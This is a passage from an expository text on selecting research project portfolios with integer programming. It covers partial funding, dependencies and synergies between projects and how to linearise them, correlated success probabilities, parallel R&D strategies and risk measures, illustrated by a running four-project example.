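O'Neill and colleagues keep one price for the resource and add a separate payment for each yes-or-no decision. They solve the integer program first, fix the yes-or-no variables at their best values, and then calculate the payments from the linear program that remains. For example, the foundation could keep its price of 1.9, give C a subsidy of 0.5 and charge A a fee of 0.6. Its panels would then have no reason to depart from B and C, although they would not be worse off if they did. But the foundation can calculate these payments only after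 it has found the best set of projects, so they are useful only for carrying out the decision.

With several budgets, the simplest approach is often to solve the problem again with different amounts. In the 28-project problem, the best portfolio is worth $95,677 when both budgets are $300. Adding $300 to the first budget raises that value by $3,119, and adding $300 to the second raises it by $23,660. Raising both by $300 adds $45,601, far more than the sum of the two separate gains. Changes this large could have a similar effect in a linear program, so indivisibility may not be the whole explanation. A funder negotiating her budgets would still learn more from these four figures than from one price for each budget.

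### Offering a smaller version

Many applicants could do something useful with less than they asked for, and the whole-project model can allow for this by treating a smaller version as a separate option. Suppose the researchers behind B can run a reduced study, B′, which costs 4 and is worth 7. The funder adds a variable for B′ and one constraint:

x_B + x_B′ ≤ 1

She can now choose the full study, the reduced one or neither. With a budget of 10, the best portfolio becomes A and B′, worth 19. The constraint is the standard way to express mutual exclusion, one of the project relationships in Weingartner's survey. Without it, the best portfolio for a budget of 9 would appear to be B and B′, worth 16.5, and the funder would pay twice for much the same research.

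A funder only needs to know whether B′ is worth more than 6.5, because above that value A and B′ beat B and C. The reduced study would then have to keep at least 68% of the full study's value for 80% of the money. The researchers may be able to judge whether it would, even if they cannot give B′ an exact value.

The values of the versions can follow any pattern. If a clinical trial is useless below a certain size, the list contains no version below that size. If the first half of a project yields most of the benefit, the half-size version gets most of the value. A version can also have a later starting date. The drawback is that somebody has to estimate a cost and a value for every version, so a hundred projects with three versions each require three hundred pairs of estimates.

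When funding can vary continuously, Arratia Martínez and López Irarragorri give each task a yes-or-no variable, z, and a funding amount, r. For a task that needs between 3 and 5 units of money, the constraint is 3z ≤ r ≤ 5z, so the task gets either nothing (z = 0) or between 3 and 5 units (z = 1). An accepted task contributes a fixed value plus an amount proportional to r. This represents a minimum useful grant without listing many versions of the task, but it assumes that every dollar above the minimum adds the same value.

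Funders who set budgets for whole programmes may not need yes-or-no variables. *Dynamic Portfolio Selection of NPD Programs Using Marginal Returns*, a paper on new product development, observes that a company can usually give a product line somewhat more or less money and get a higher or lower benefit. The company can then allocate its budget by comparing marginal returns.

Beaujon, Marin and McDonald (2001), in *Balancing and optimizing a portfolio of R&D projects*, go furthest towards partial funding. They start with a model that funds each project whole or not at all, within limits on capital, staff and other resources, and then let the funder pay for any fraction of a project. If value rises in proportion to funding, this linear relaxation describes the problem exactly. They recommend the linear version despite doubting that value is proportional, partly because a funder can solve even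 fairly large problems in a spreadsheet.

This recommendation is more reasonable than it may sound because few projects can be partly funded. If the model has six limits and two hundred projects, the solution partly funds at most six, and the funder can ask those applicants what they would do with the reduced amount. If one says the money would be useless, the funder can reject that project or look for the missing funds. The linear version is less suitable when most projects have diminishing returns, because it funds nearly every project fully or not at all, whereas the best plan might give many of them a little less than they requested.

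Beaujon and colleagues also varied the values they had assigned to the projects, because no method of measuring value is generally accepted. The solution to their General Motors test problem was fairly robust to quite large changes, although they warn that this may not hold for other problems. In the four-project example, however, raising A's value by about 13%, from 12 to 13.6, would make A and D the best portfolio instead of B and C.

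## How are dependencies between projects written into the model?

So far, each of the four projects in the example has had a fixed cost and value, but interactions can make these depend on which other projects the funder chooses. Interactions hardly matter to a funder who can choose only one project, as *Bounds in Tree-Based Approaches to Generate Project Portfolios* notes, although even then she cannot choose a project that requires another. With a budget of 10, the funder can afford two projects, and a modest interaction can change which two she should pick.

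Researchers mostly classify interactions between projects by what they affect. A resource interaction changes what the projects cost, as when two experiments share a microscope. In a technical interaction, one project may require another, rule it out, or improve its results. A benefit interaction makes projects worth more together than separately, in which case they are complements, or less, in which case they are substitutes. *A model for the selection of interdependent R&D projects* (Aaker and Tyebjee, 1978) includes all three types in one model. *A model for R&D project selection* (Schmidt, 1993) instead lists resource, benefit and outcome interactions, where an outcome interaction means that one project affects another's chance of success.

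Dependencies between projects have been discussed for as long as integer programming has been used to choose projects. Rungi (2010), in *Interdependencies among projects in project portfolio management*, repeats the view that H. Martin Weingartner and Stanley Reiter first discussed them in 1963. Weingartner's 1966 survey drew on linear, integer and dynamic programming, as well as a procedure of Reiter's. Rungi, who reviewed about 200 sources, reports that the techniques most popular with decision-makers, such as scoring and ranking, have nevertheless been criticized for ignoring relationships between projects.

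### Prerequisites and exclusions

Suppose that project B is a drug trial and needs a laboratory test that D would develop. The funder adds one constraint:

x_B ≤ x_D

If she rejects D, x_D is 0, so x_B must be 0 as well. If she accepts D, x_B can be 0 or 1, so D can go ahead without B. With a budget of 10 she can no longer choose B and C, because she would have to fund D too, and the three cost 14. Her best portfolio becomes A and D, worth 17, which is 1.5 less than B and C. With a budget of 14 the dependency would not change her choice, because B, C and D were already the best portfolio.

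Other dependencies need only small changes. If B needs both C and D, the funder writes x_B ≤ x_C and x_B ≤ x_D. If B needs at least one of them, she writes x_B ≤ x_C + x_D. If B and D each need the other, she writes x_B = x_D, which makes them a single project that costs 9 and is worth 14.5. When one piece of research makes several development projects feasible, as in Brandenburg and Stedry's model, each development project gets its own constraint.

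The first two constraints are better kept separate than combined into one, 2x_B ≤ x_C + x_D. Both versions allow exactly the same portfolios of whole projects, but the combined constraint would let the linear relaxation fund half of B with D accepted and C rejected, which the separate constraints forbid. The separate version therefore gives an upper bound that is at least as close to the true optimum, and sometimes closer.

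A prerequisite often has to finish first, not merely receive money. Rungi describes a 1999 integer program by Ghasemzadeh, Archer and Iyogun with one constraint to ensure that the funder selects every precursor of a selected project and another to ensure that the precursors finish before it starts. Both requirements fit into one family of inequalities. Let x_B,t equal 1 if B starts in year t, and let D take d years. Then for every year t:

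x_B,t ≤ x_D,1 + x_D,2 + … + x_D,t−d

If D takes two years, B cannot start in year 1 or 2. B can start in year 3 only if D started in year 1, and in year 4 only if D started in year 1 or 2. These constraints guarantee that D finishes before B starts, but not that D succeeds.

For two projects that exclude each other, the constraint is the one that kept the funder from buying both the full and the reduced version of B:

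x_i + x_j ≤ 1

If B and C need the same site at the same time, for instance, the best remaining portfolio is again A and D. When at most one of B, C and D can go ahead, the funder could write one such constraint for each pair, but the single constraint x_B + x_C + x_D ≤ 1 is better. It limits the total funded in the relaxation to one project, whereas the three pairwise constraints allow half of each project, or one and a half in total.

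Rungi mentions competing technologies as an example of projects that may be mutually exclusive. A constraint that allows only one of them is often too strict for research, since it would have stopped a funder from backing both Nash and De Giorgi. It suits projects that physically cannot coexist, or versions of the same proposal. If projects only duplicate part of each other's work, the funder needs a way to set their joint value below the sum of their separate values.

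### A bonus or a loss for a pair

She can do this by adding a product to the quantity she maximises. If projects i and j are worth s more together than the sum of their separate values, the extra term is:

s·x_i·x_j

The product x_i·x_j equals 1 if the portfolio contains both projects and 0 otherwise, so the portfolio gets the bonus s only when it contains both. If the two projects are substitutes, s is negative.

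If A and D are complements with a synergy of 3, the value to maximise becomes 12x_A + 9.5x_B + 9x_C + 5x_D + 3x_A·x_D. A and D are then worth 12 + 5 + 3 = 20, more than the 18.5 from B and C. Without the synergy, A and D are worth 17, so it must exceed 1.5 to change the choice. The funder may find it easier to judge whether the synergy exceeds 1.5 than to estimate its size.

D had the lowest total value and the lowest value per unit of cost of the four projects, yet it belongs in the best portfolio. Stummer and Heidenberger (2003), in *Interactive R&D portfolio analysis with project interdependencies and time profiles of multiple objectives*, screen proposals to keep their number manageable before applying an integer program. This order is sensible for a laboratory with hundreds of proposals, but a funder whose screen judged each proposal in isolation would reject D before considering its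 effect on A.

Substitutes are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. If B and C overlap, so that funding both reduces their combined value by 2, the pair is worth 16.5 and the best portfolio is A and D at 17. Any reduction above 1.5 leads to the same choice.

Czajkowski and Jones (1986), in *Selecting interrelated R & D projects in space technology planning*, dealt with both technical and benefit interactions in NASA's planning of Earth resources programmes. They distinguished technologies that enable something from technologies that enhance its value. For example, a satellite may be impossible without a certain power supply but more useful with a better sensor. A model would represent the need for the power supply with a prerequisite constraint and the sensor's added value with a product term.

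A product term is unnecessary if the enhancing project has no value of its own. Suppose a fifth project, E, costs 4 and adds 7 to the value of A, but is worthless without A. The funder can write 7x_A·x_E, or she can give E an ordinary value of 7 and require x_E ≤ x_A. Both versions make A and E the best portfolio at a budget of 10, with a value of 19. If E were also worth 2 by itself, the constraint would wrongly prevent her from funding it alone, and she would need the product term.

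Czajkowski and Jones's procedure separates the sets of technologies worth considering from the sets that these dominate. In their NASA example, this greatly reduced an unmanageable number of sets. When projects interact, however, comparing partly built sets by their cost and value so far can discard part of the best set. Weingartner and Ness's program discards C because B costs the same and is worth more. If C and D had a synergy of 5, they would be the best pair, worth 19 together, but the program would already have discarded C.

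### Replacing the product

A product of two variables makes the problem nonlinear, so the methods for linear programs no longer apply directly. Fortunately the variables here can only be 0 or 1, and for such variables an exact linear replacement exists. The funder introduces a new variable y to stand for x_i·x_j, writes s·y in place of the product, and adds these constraints:

y ≤ x_i

y ≤ x_j

y ≥ x_i + x_j − 1

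y ≥ 0

The table shows that they leave y no freedom.

| x_i | x_j | y is at most | y is at least | So y equals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The funder does not have to require y to be a whole number, because y will be whole whenever x_i and x_j are. One can think of y as an artificial project that costs nothing, is worth s, and goes ahead exactly when both real projects do.

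The sign of s determines which inequalities are needed. When s is positive, increasing y increases the total, so maximisation raises y to the limit set by y ≤ x_i and y ≤ x_j, and the third inequality is redundant. If the funder left out the first two and only required y ≤ 1, the solution would be B and C, with the bonus of 3 for A and D wrongly included in the total of 21.5.

When s is negative, the maximisation pushes y down, so the binding inequalities are y ≥ x_i + x_j − 1 and y ≥ 0, and the upper limits are redundant. If the funder left out y ≥ x_B + x_C − 1 in the overlap example, y would be 0, and B and C would appear to be worth 18.5, with no loss from the overlap.

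The sign also affects how close the relaxation's bound is to the value of the best whole portfolio. With the synergy of 3 between A and D, the relaxation funds both projects in full and gives a value of 20. Since this solution contains no fractions, it is also the best portfolio of whole projects. With the overlap loss of 2 between B and C, the relaxation still gives 19.6, from A and four fifths of B, but the best whole portfolio falls to 17. The bound is now 2.6 too high, compared with 1.1 originally. The relaxation can also fund half of B and half of C without incurring the loss, because ½ + ½ − 1 = 0.

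A linear model can represent dependencies between projects if it has variables for pairs of projects. A plain linear program with one variable per project assumes there are none. The survey literature that Rungi quotes says this of linear programming models in general. Santhanam and Kyparisis used variables for pairs in *A decision model for interdependent information system project selection* (1996). They wrote a nonlinear 0–1 model with benefit, resource and technical interactions, then linearised it. They applied it to real data on a choice among information systems and compared its performance with that of existing selection models. Rungi's example of a dependency is similar, with a reporting system for executives that needs a basic accounting system underneath it.

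These interactions make the model larger, but the funder needs a y only for the pairs that interact. She can record their values of s in a square table, much as Boeing did with its dependency matrix. If thirty pairs interact, she adds thirty variables and often no more than sixty constraints, besides the requirement that each y is not negative, because only some of the inequalities bind for each sign of s.

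### Shared costs

If A and B can share a piece of equipment and save 1, the product belongs in the budget rather than in the value:

6x_A + 5x_B + 5x_C + 4x_D − x_A·x_B ≤ 10

Together, A and B used to cost 11, which exceeded the budget of 10. They now cost 10 and are worth 21.5, so they are the best portfolio. The saving of 1 raises the total value by 3, as one more unit of budget would have done. A saving of 0.9 would have added nothing, because the pair would still have exceeded the budget and the saving applies only when both are chosen.

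The funder can replace x_A·x_B with y here too. Because a saving loosens the budget, she needs the upper limits y ≤ x_A and y ≤ x_B. Otherwise she could claim the discount without funding both projects. If A and B instead competed for the same statistician, and funding both meant hiring a second one at a cost of 1, the product would have a plus sign and she would need y ≥ x_A + x_B − 1.

A budget limit becomes a quadratic constraint when it includes products of two project-selection variables. Schmidt's model allocates several resources and has several such constraints. He solves it by branch and bound, a search that splits the problem into cases and discards any that cannot beat the best portfolio found so far. His main addition was to account for the combined effect of benefit, outcome and resource interactions within one set of projects.

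A model needs to include both effects because similarity between projects can lower their cost and also reduce their combined value. Two projects that use the same equipment may also address much the same question. If A and B save 1 in cost but lose 4 in value through overlap, they are worth 17.5 together, and the funder should go back to B and C, which are worth 18.5. A model that included only the cost saving would select A and B.

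All the inequalities are necessary in this case, since the saving pushes y up and the loss pushes it down. With a budget of 11, for example, the funder can afford A and B without the saving. If she left out the lower limit, y could stay at 0, and the model would value the pair at 21.5 instead of 17.5. She would then choose A and B over A and C, which cost 11 and are worth 21.

### Where the numbers come from

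Each s is another estimate that someone has to supply, and it can be hard to make. An engineer can say what a better battery would do, but may not know how much more the battery is worth if the company also funds a lighter frame. Aaker and Tyebjee's model came with a structure for collecting inputs, meant to help people across an organisation pass on their knowledge and opinions to the planners.

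In *Economic Models for R and D Project Selection* (1984), Fox, Baker and Bryant argue that assessing interactions directly is difficult, partly because managers lack a framework that relates the types of interaction to the benefit of a project or portfolio. They instead model how each project affects profitability and derive the interactions from the calculation. They call these present-value interactions and show that they exist even between projects with none of the traditional interactions.

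Suppose a company sells 100 units of a product at a profit of $10 each, for a total of $1,000. One project would raise the profit per unit to $12, and another would raise sales to 120 units. Either project alone would add $200. Together they would raise the total to 120 × $12 = $1,440, an increase of $440. The extra $40 comes from earning the additional $2 on each of the 20 extra units, and it arises even if the projects share no staff, equipment or science.

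The value of s can also be negative. If each of 100 units costs $10 to make, and each of two projects would cut the unit cost by 20%, either project alone saves $200. Both together cut the unit cost to $6.40, because the second 20% applies to $8 rather than $10. They save $360, which is $40 less than the sum of their separate savings, so s is −40.

Nobody had to estimate s in either case, because the interaction follows from the experts' figures for margins, sales and unit costs. In Fox and colleagues' example, ignoring present-value interactions leads to the wrong choice of projects and the wrong allocation of resources. A public funder has no profits to model, but she can use the same approach if she can say what the benefit depends on. For instance, the benefit of a vaccine programme is roughly the number of people it reaches times the protection each one gets, so a project that improves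 delivery and one that improves the vaccine are complements for the same reason as a project that raises the margin and one that raises sales.

This approach relies on the model of benefits, which may itself be wrong. If the company had to cut its price to reach 120 units, for example, the two projects would interact differently. Where no such model is credible, a funder may be able to get only a range for the size of an interaction. *Robust portfolio modeling with incomplete cost information and project interdependencies* (Liesiö, Mild and Salo, 2008) includes both interactions and incomplete information in a zero-one linear program with several objectives. In the four-project example, a range of 2 to 5 for the synergy between A and D would be enough, since every figure in it exceeds 1.5.

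Dependencies on projects already under way are easier to model. If the funder committed to A last year, x_A is fixed at 1, so the term 3x_A·x_D becomes 3x_D and the value of D rises from 5 to 8. Leaving A out of the calculation because its money is spent would be a mistake, since A may raise or lower the value of the new proposals.

### Groups of three or more

Some results need three projects at once. A new treatment might require a drug, a way to deliver it and a test to find the patients, with no benefit from any two. The linearisation extends directly. For a bonus that requires all of projects i, j and k, the constraints are y ≤ x_i, y ≤ x_j, y ≤ x_k, y ≥ 0 and:

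y ≥ x_i + x_j + x_k − 2

For m projects, the last number is m − 1. As before, the upper limits matter when the interaction is positive and the lower limits when it is negative.

A bonus can also depend on how many projects the funder chooses from a group. If any two of three surveys are enough for a useful comparison, she can write 2y ≤ x_i + x_j + x_k and require y to be 0 or 1. This time the whole-number requirement is necessary, because without it a single survey would allow y = ½ and earn half the bonus, even though one survey can't provide the comparison.

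Approximating such cases with terms for pairs can lead the funder to choose the wrong projects, although pairs are easier to list and to ask experts about. Suppose A, C and D produce a bonus of 6 if the funder chooses all three, and no bonus if she chooses only two. The pairwise terms must sum to 6 to give the right total for all three, so she might give each pair a synergy of 2. At a budget of 10, the model then values A and D at 19 and recommends them over B and C. Without C, however, A and D are worth only 17, which is 1.5 less than B and C.

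Dividing the 6 unequally among the pairs shifts the error without removing it. She could assign all 6 to the pair A and C, which costs 11 and so exceeds the budget of 10. The model would then correctly choose B and C. With a budget of 11, though, it would value A and C at 27 and prefer them to A and B, even though A and C are really worth 21 and A and B are worth 21.5. No set of pairwise terms can be right for all three pairs and for the full group, because the pairs require every term to be zero and the full group requires the terms to sum to 6.

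With overlaps, the pairwise model errs in the opposite direction and undervalues groups of three or more projects. Suppose several surveys each collect the same core data, worth 4, and some data of their own, worth 1. One survey is worth 5 and two are worth 6 instead of 10, so the pairwise loss is 4. Three surveys are worth 7, but the model subtracts 4 for each of the three pairs and gets 15 − 12 = 3. Four surveys are worth 8, but the model subtracts 4 six times and gets 20 − 24 = −4.

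Here it is best to model what the projects have in common. Let y represent having the core data, which is worth 4, and let each survey be worth 1. With the constraints y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ and y ≤ 1, the portfolio gets the core data if it contains at least one survey, and the value of the data is counted only once.

Shared equipment works the same way. In the example where A and B shared an item costing 1, let z = 1 if the funder buys it, and write:

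5x_A + 4x_B + 5x_C + 4x_D + z ≤ 10, with x_A ≤ z and x_B ≤ z

A alone still costs 6, B alone costs 5, and the two together cost 10. If C could use the item as well, its separate cost would fall to 4 and it would get its own constraint, x_C ≤ z. All three projects would then cost 14, because the funder would buy the item once instead of three times and save 2. Subtracting a saving of 1 for each of the three pairs would give 13, which is too low. With a budget of 13, the pairwise model would allow a portfolio that the funder could not pay for.

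### Synergy and covariance

The mean-variance model's formula for variance also multiplies two variables, in the term XᵢXⱼσᵢⱼ for each pair of securities. This term looks much like s·x_i·x_j, but a synergy changes how much the funder can expect to gain, whereas a covariance changes only how uncertain that gain is.

Suppose the values of projects A and D are uncertain, with averages of 12 and 5, standard deviations of 4 and 2, and a correlation of 0.5. The covariance is 0.5 × 4 × 2 = 4. If the funder chooses both, the expected value is 17 and the variance is 4² + 2² + 2 × 4 = 28. With no correlation, the variance would be 20 and the expected value would still be 17. A synergy known to be worth 3 would instead raise the expected value to 20 and leave the variance unchanged.

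A funder who dislikes risk might maximise the expected value minus some multiple λ of the variance. The coefficient of x_A·x_D is then s − 2λσ_AD, which combines the synergy and the covariance. If λ is 0.1, it is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2. The same linearisation works for this combined term, and the model can be solved without separating the two parts. The funder still needs to know them separately, because λ depends on her attitude to risk and s does not. If she stops caring about risk, λ becomes 0 and every covariance drops out, but the synergy remains.

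A modeler generally cannot imitate a synergy between two projects by entering a false covariance. At λ = 0.1, a bonus of 3 would require a covariance of −15. But if the projects' standard deviations are 4 and 2, the covariance cannot be lower than −8, the negative of their product.

Early work on capital budgeting, including Weingartner's survey, treated relationships that arise from random outcomes separately from exclusion and dependence. *Capital-Budgeting Decisions Involving Combinations of Risky Investments* (1966) deals with the first kind, in the form of covariance. It evaluates combinations of projects by what they add to the whole firm's expected net present value and variance, and it shows that a realistic estimate of the risk has to include the firm's existing projects.

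Correlation can still affect the size of a synergy. In the example of the two mathematicians, the funder needs only one proof, so the correlation changes the pair's expected value as well as its variance. She therefore has to include the change in expected value in s, because it matters even if she is indifferent to risk.

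## How does uncertainty about success change the choice?

Suppose each of two projects succeeds with probability p. Their outcome correlation, r, measures how strongly they tend to succeed or fail together. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, each outcome has a variance of p(1 − p), so the covariance of the two outcomes is r·p(1 − p). The covariance also equals the chance that both succeed minus p². Setting the two expressions equal gives:

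chance that both succeed = p² + r·p(1 − p)

Adding the two projects' separate chances counts the case of joint success twice. Subtracting it once gives:

chance that at least one succeeds = 2p − p² − r·p(1 − p)

When r is positive, it is as if the projects shared a single fate with probability r and were independent the rest of the time. With p = 0.5, the chances are:

| | r = 0 | r = 0.4 | r = 1 |
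| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both succeed | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Exactly one succeeds | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| At least one succeeds | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.5 |

If the projects are two attempts at the same proof, worth 10, and each has a 50% chance of success, a correlation of 0.4 between their outcomes lowers the pair's expected value from 7.5 to 6.5. If instead one project develops a drug and the other a way to deliver it, and the treatment is worth 10 only if both succeed, the same correlation raises the expected value from 2.5 to 3.5. The value rises because correlation makes it less likely that one project succeeds while the other fails, which would leave no usable treatment.

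A variance penalty does not capture this difference. If the funder values each project's success at 5 and adds the two values, the expected value is 5 at any correlation, but the variance rises from 12.5 to 17.5 as r rises from 0 to 0.4. The penalty therefore makes every pair less attractive as correlation rises, including the drug and its delivery method. Including the probability that both projects succeed in the pair's product term corrects this. The term is −10 times that probability for the two proofs and +10 times that probability for the two parts of the treatment.

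When a funder needs only one of two projects to succeed, it can accept a lower chance of success on each if their outcomes are independent. Two independent projects with a 41% chance each are about as likely to produce at least one success as two projects with a 50% chance each and a correlation of 0.4. If the funder needs both projects to succeed, two independent ones would each need a 59% chance to match the correlated pair.

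Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, study this trade-off for alternatives. In their two-outcome model, research teams can make their projects less correlated only by choosing approaches that are less likely to work. A team that moves away from its rival's approach raises the chance that one succeeds when the other fails. Society benefits, but the team ignores this because the winner takes most of the reward. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that competing teams choose projects that are too similar. If so, a funder who simply picks the best proposals on a question may end up with several versions of the same idea.

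Correlation can also be negative. Dasgupta and Maskin mention problems in basic research that have only one right approach, which nobody can identify in advance. If exactly one of two approaches would succeed, each with probability 0.5, funding both guarantees a success, and r is −1.

A funder who favors correlation between required projects should remember that the formulas hold p fixed. Suppose two projects each have a 50% chance of success if a new instrument works, and no chance otherwise. The instrument works with probability 0.8, so each project's overall chance is 0.4. If both projects use the same instrument, they both succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. If they use separate instruments of equal reliability, that probability is 0.4² = 0.16. Sharing is therefore better when both projects are required, but a proven instrument, certain to work, would raise the probability to 0.25.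 If only one project needs to succeed, separate instruments are better, because they give a 64% chance of at least one success, compared with 60% for a shared instrument.

With three or more projects, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the probability that at least one succeeds. Suppose three projects each have a 50% chance of success, and no two are correlated. If they are fully independent, at least one succeeds with probability 0.875. But if the third succeeds exactly when the first two have the same outcome, every pair is still uncorrelated and at least one project always succeeds. A funder with many related projects is therefore better off listing the causes they share, such as a theory or an instrument, than filling in a table of correlations.

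### Dividing projects among required components

Suppose the funder of the drug and its delivery method can afford four projects of equal cost, each with an independent 50% chance of success. She can divide them between the two in several ways.

| Drug projects | Delivery projects | Chance of a drug | Chance of a delivery method | Chance of a treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
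| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.9375 | 0 | 0 |

Putting all four on the drug makes a drug almost certain but rules out a treatment. So she should first fund every required component, then diversify among the alternatives for each. If she cannot afford every component, and none has any value by itself, she should fund none.

An even split is best here only because the projects are equally likely to succeed. If each drug project had an 80% chance of success and each delivery project 30%, one drug project and three delivery projects would give a 0.8 × 0.657 = 0.53 chance of getting both components, while two of each would give 0.96 × 0.51 = 0.49. After covering both components, she should give each further project to the component whose chance it raises by the largest proportion.

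The rule also weakens if one component is useful without the other. Suppose again that each project has a 50% chance of success, and that the treatment is worth 10 and a drug without a delivery method is worth w. Putting two projects on each component is still best if w is below 5. If w is between 5 and 8.75, she should put three projects on the drug and one on the delivery method. If w is above 8.75, she should put all four on the drug.

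Which projects are correlated can matter more than how strongly they are correlated. Suppose one drug project and one delivery project rest on the same theory and succeed or fail together, while the other drug and delivery projects rest on a second, independent theory. The funder gets a treatment if either theory is right, which has a probability of 0.75. If instead both drug projects rest on one theory and both delivery projects on the other, she needs both theories to be right, and her chance falls to 0.25. The number of successful projects has the same mean and variance in both cases, so a mean-variance model that adds up the projects' separate values rates them equally.

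The Second World War atomic bomb programme had something like this structure, since a bomb needed both fissionable material and a working design. According to Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011), the American authorities initially supported five ways of producing the material, each expected in 1942 to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. They also supported two designs, one using uranium and the other plutonium. The ranking of the five methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so choosing the apparent favourite early would have been risky.

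Each design used its own material, so parts from different designs could not be combined freely. This makes alternatives less valuable. If the four independent projects in the table formed two pairs, and each drug worked only with the delivery method in its own pair, the chance of getting a treatment would fall from 0.5625 to 0.4375.

Researchers have studied such parallel strategies since the 1950s. Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, studied actual projects and found that managers could collect the economic data needed to choose between parallel and sequential work, and that ignoring those data was costly. Bard (1985), in *Parallel Funding of R&D Tasks with Probabilistic Outcomes*, extended the problem to redundant tasks across several stages or components of a project. His method combines simulation with dynamic programming. It always found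 the best plan in examples based on a solar module, though collecting the data took far more effort than the computation.

According to *Optimal parallel funding of research and development projects* (1999), funding too many parallel teams stretches resources too thin, while funding too few may miss an exceptional result. Suppose a single team with a budget of 4 has a 60% chance of success, two teams with 2 each have a 40% chance apiece, and four teams with 1 each have a 15% chance apiece. If the teams are independent, the chance of at least one success is 60% with one team, 64% with two and 48% with four. *On closed-form solutions of a resource allocation problem in parallel funding* (2000) combines this choice with dividing the budget among components. The manager chooses how much each component gets, how many teams work on it and how much each team receives.

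### Mean-variance with yes-or-no variables

Indivisibility alone is no obstacle to using Markowitz's measure of risk. The funder keeps the knapsack problem's budget limit and yes-or-no variables, and subtracts λ times the portfolio's variance from its expected value. If μⱼ is the expected value of project j when funded in full and σᵢⱼ is again the covariance of projects i and j, she maximises:

Σⱼ μⱼxⱼ − λ Σᵢ Σⱼ σᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

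Because xⱼ is 0 or 1, xⱼ² = xⱼ, so a project's own variance is a deduction from its value, and only the covariances need product terms.

In the running example with its budget of 10, suppose the projects' values are averages. As before, A and D have standard deviations of 4 and 2, while B and C each have a standard deviation of 4. The correlation is 0.5 within each of these pairs, and all other pairs are uncorrelated. B and C together have an expected value of 18.5 and a variance of 48, while A and D together have an expected value of 17 and a variance of 28. With λ = 0.1, the penalised values are 13.7 for B and C and 14.2 for A and D, so she should choose A and D. If B and C were uncorrelated, their variance would be 32 and their penalised value 15.3, so she should choose them instead. The model therefore still shows when a portfolio depends too heavily on the same chance events.

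The efficient frontier also becomes a finite set of portfolios instead of a curve, and some of these portfolios may not be the best choice for any λ. In the example, a funder who refuses to accept a variance above 16 should choose A alone, worth 12. But no λ selects A alone, because it beats B and D together only if λ is above 0.625 and beats D alone only if λ is below about 0.583. Salo, Andelmin and Oliveira (2019), in *Decision Programming for Mixed-Integer Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty*, point out more generally that weighting several objectives may fail to generate every efficient choice. A funder with a definite limit should instead maximise expected value subject to that limit, as Gustafsson (2005) does for much of his analysis in *Portfolio Optimization Models for Project Valuation*.

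### Does a research funder need to avoid variance?

A funder often does not need to account for risk separately, because most of it averages out if she funds many small, independent projects. Suppose she funds 100 projects, each with a 10% chance of being worth 10 and otherwise worth nothing. The expected total is 100 and the standard deviation is 30 if the projects are independent, but the standard deviation rises to about 137 if every pair has a correlation of 0.2. Parkkali (2024), in *Risk-informed project selection for developing breakthrough technologies*, gives two circumstances in which diversification fails. The projects may be so large that the funder can support only a few, or a narrowly focused programme may support projects that all depend on the state of one industry.

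Even then, she needs a good reason to care about the spread, such as the risk that a bad run will end the programme. Parkkali notes that companies and public agencies are under pressure to show short-term results, and that a company whose ambitious research yields nothing for several years may lose its backers' trust or even collapse. A funder in this position may sensibly give up some expected value to make a run of complete failure less likely.

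Variance is a crude measure of that danger because it treats unexpectedly good results as a risk. A free project that has a 10% chance of being worth 100 and otherwise yields nothing has an expected value of 10 and a variance of 900. With λ = 0.02, the model gives it a score of 10 − 18 = −8 and rejects it, although the project could not cause a loss. I would therefore not use a variance penalty for research aimed at rare breakthroughs.

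Gustafsson describes an alternative, expected downside risk, which is the average amount by which the result falls short of a fixed target. The free project could only reduce this risk. Salo and colleagues show how to require a minimum chance of reaching a target, or a minimum average across the worst outcomes (say, the worst 5%). These measures better match the concerns of a funder who fears losing her budget.

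### Funding a little first

A funder who can stop a project after a cheap first stage, as in Pindyck's example, can also use that stage to choose among several projects.

Richard Nelson, an economist who worked at the RAND Corporation, studied this question in military aircraft development. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) found that parallel projects are easiest to justify when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Scherer retells a numerical example from Nelson's 1961 article, in which a prototype of a new fighter costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4 the design proves good and needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it proves poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds one or more prototypes and then completes one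 design, choosing a good one if it has found any.

| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One prototype | 90 | 58 |
| Two at once | 88 | 50.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three at once is the best of Nelson's parallel plans.

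The last row adds an option that Scherer says Nelson ignored, which is to build a second prototype only if the first disappoints. Waiting to see saves money but takes longer. On these figures, it is better than building two or three prototypes at once if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. Scherer also objects to treating delay as a fixed charge. The funder loses the benefit she would have had in the meantime, so important problems justify more parallel work than minor ones.

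Nelson's figures assume that the designs are independent. With a correlation of 0.4, two prototypes would include at least one good design only 54% of the time, and the expected cost would be $92.8 million instead of $88 million. The second prototype stops saving money once the correlation exceeds about 0.17, though it still saves time.

### Contingent portfolio programming

Nelson's example has one objective and no overall budget. *Contingent Portfolio Programming for the Management of Risky Projects* (Gustafsson and Salo, 2005) provides a general method for choosing many staged projects that share resources. It represents uncertainty as a tree of possible states of the world. Each project has its own sequence of decisions, such as whether to start and whether to continue, with separate later decisions for each state the funder may reach. All projects share the same tree, so projects that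 do well in the same states are correlated without a separate estimate of the correlation.

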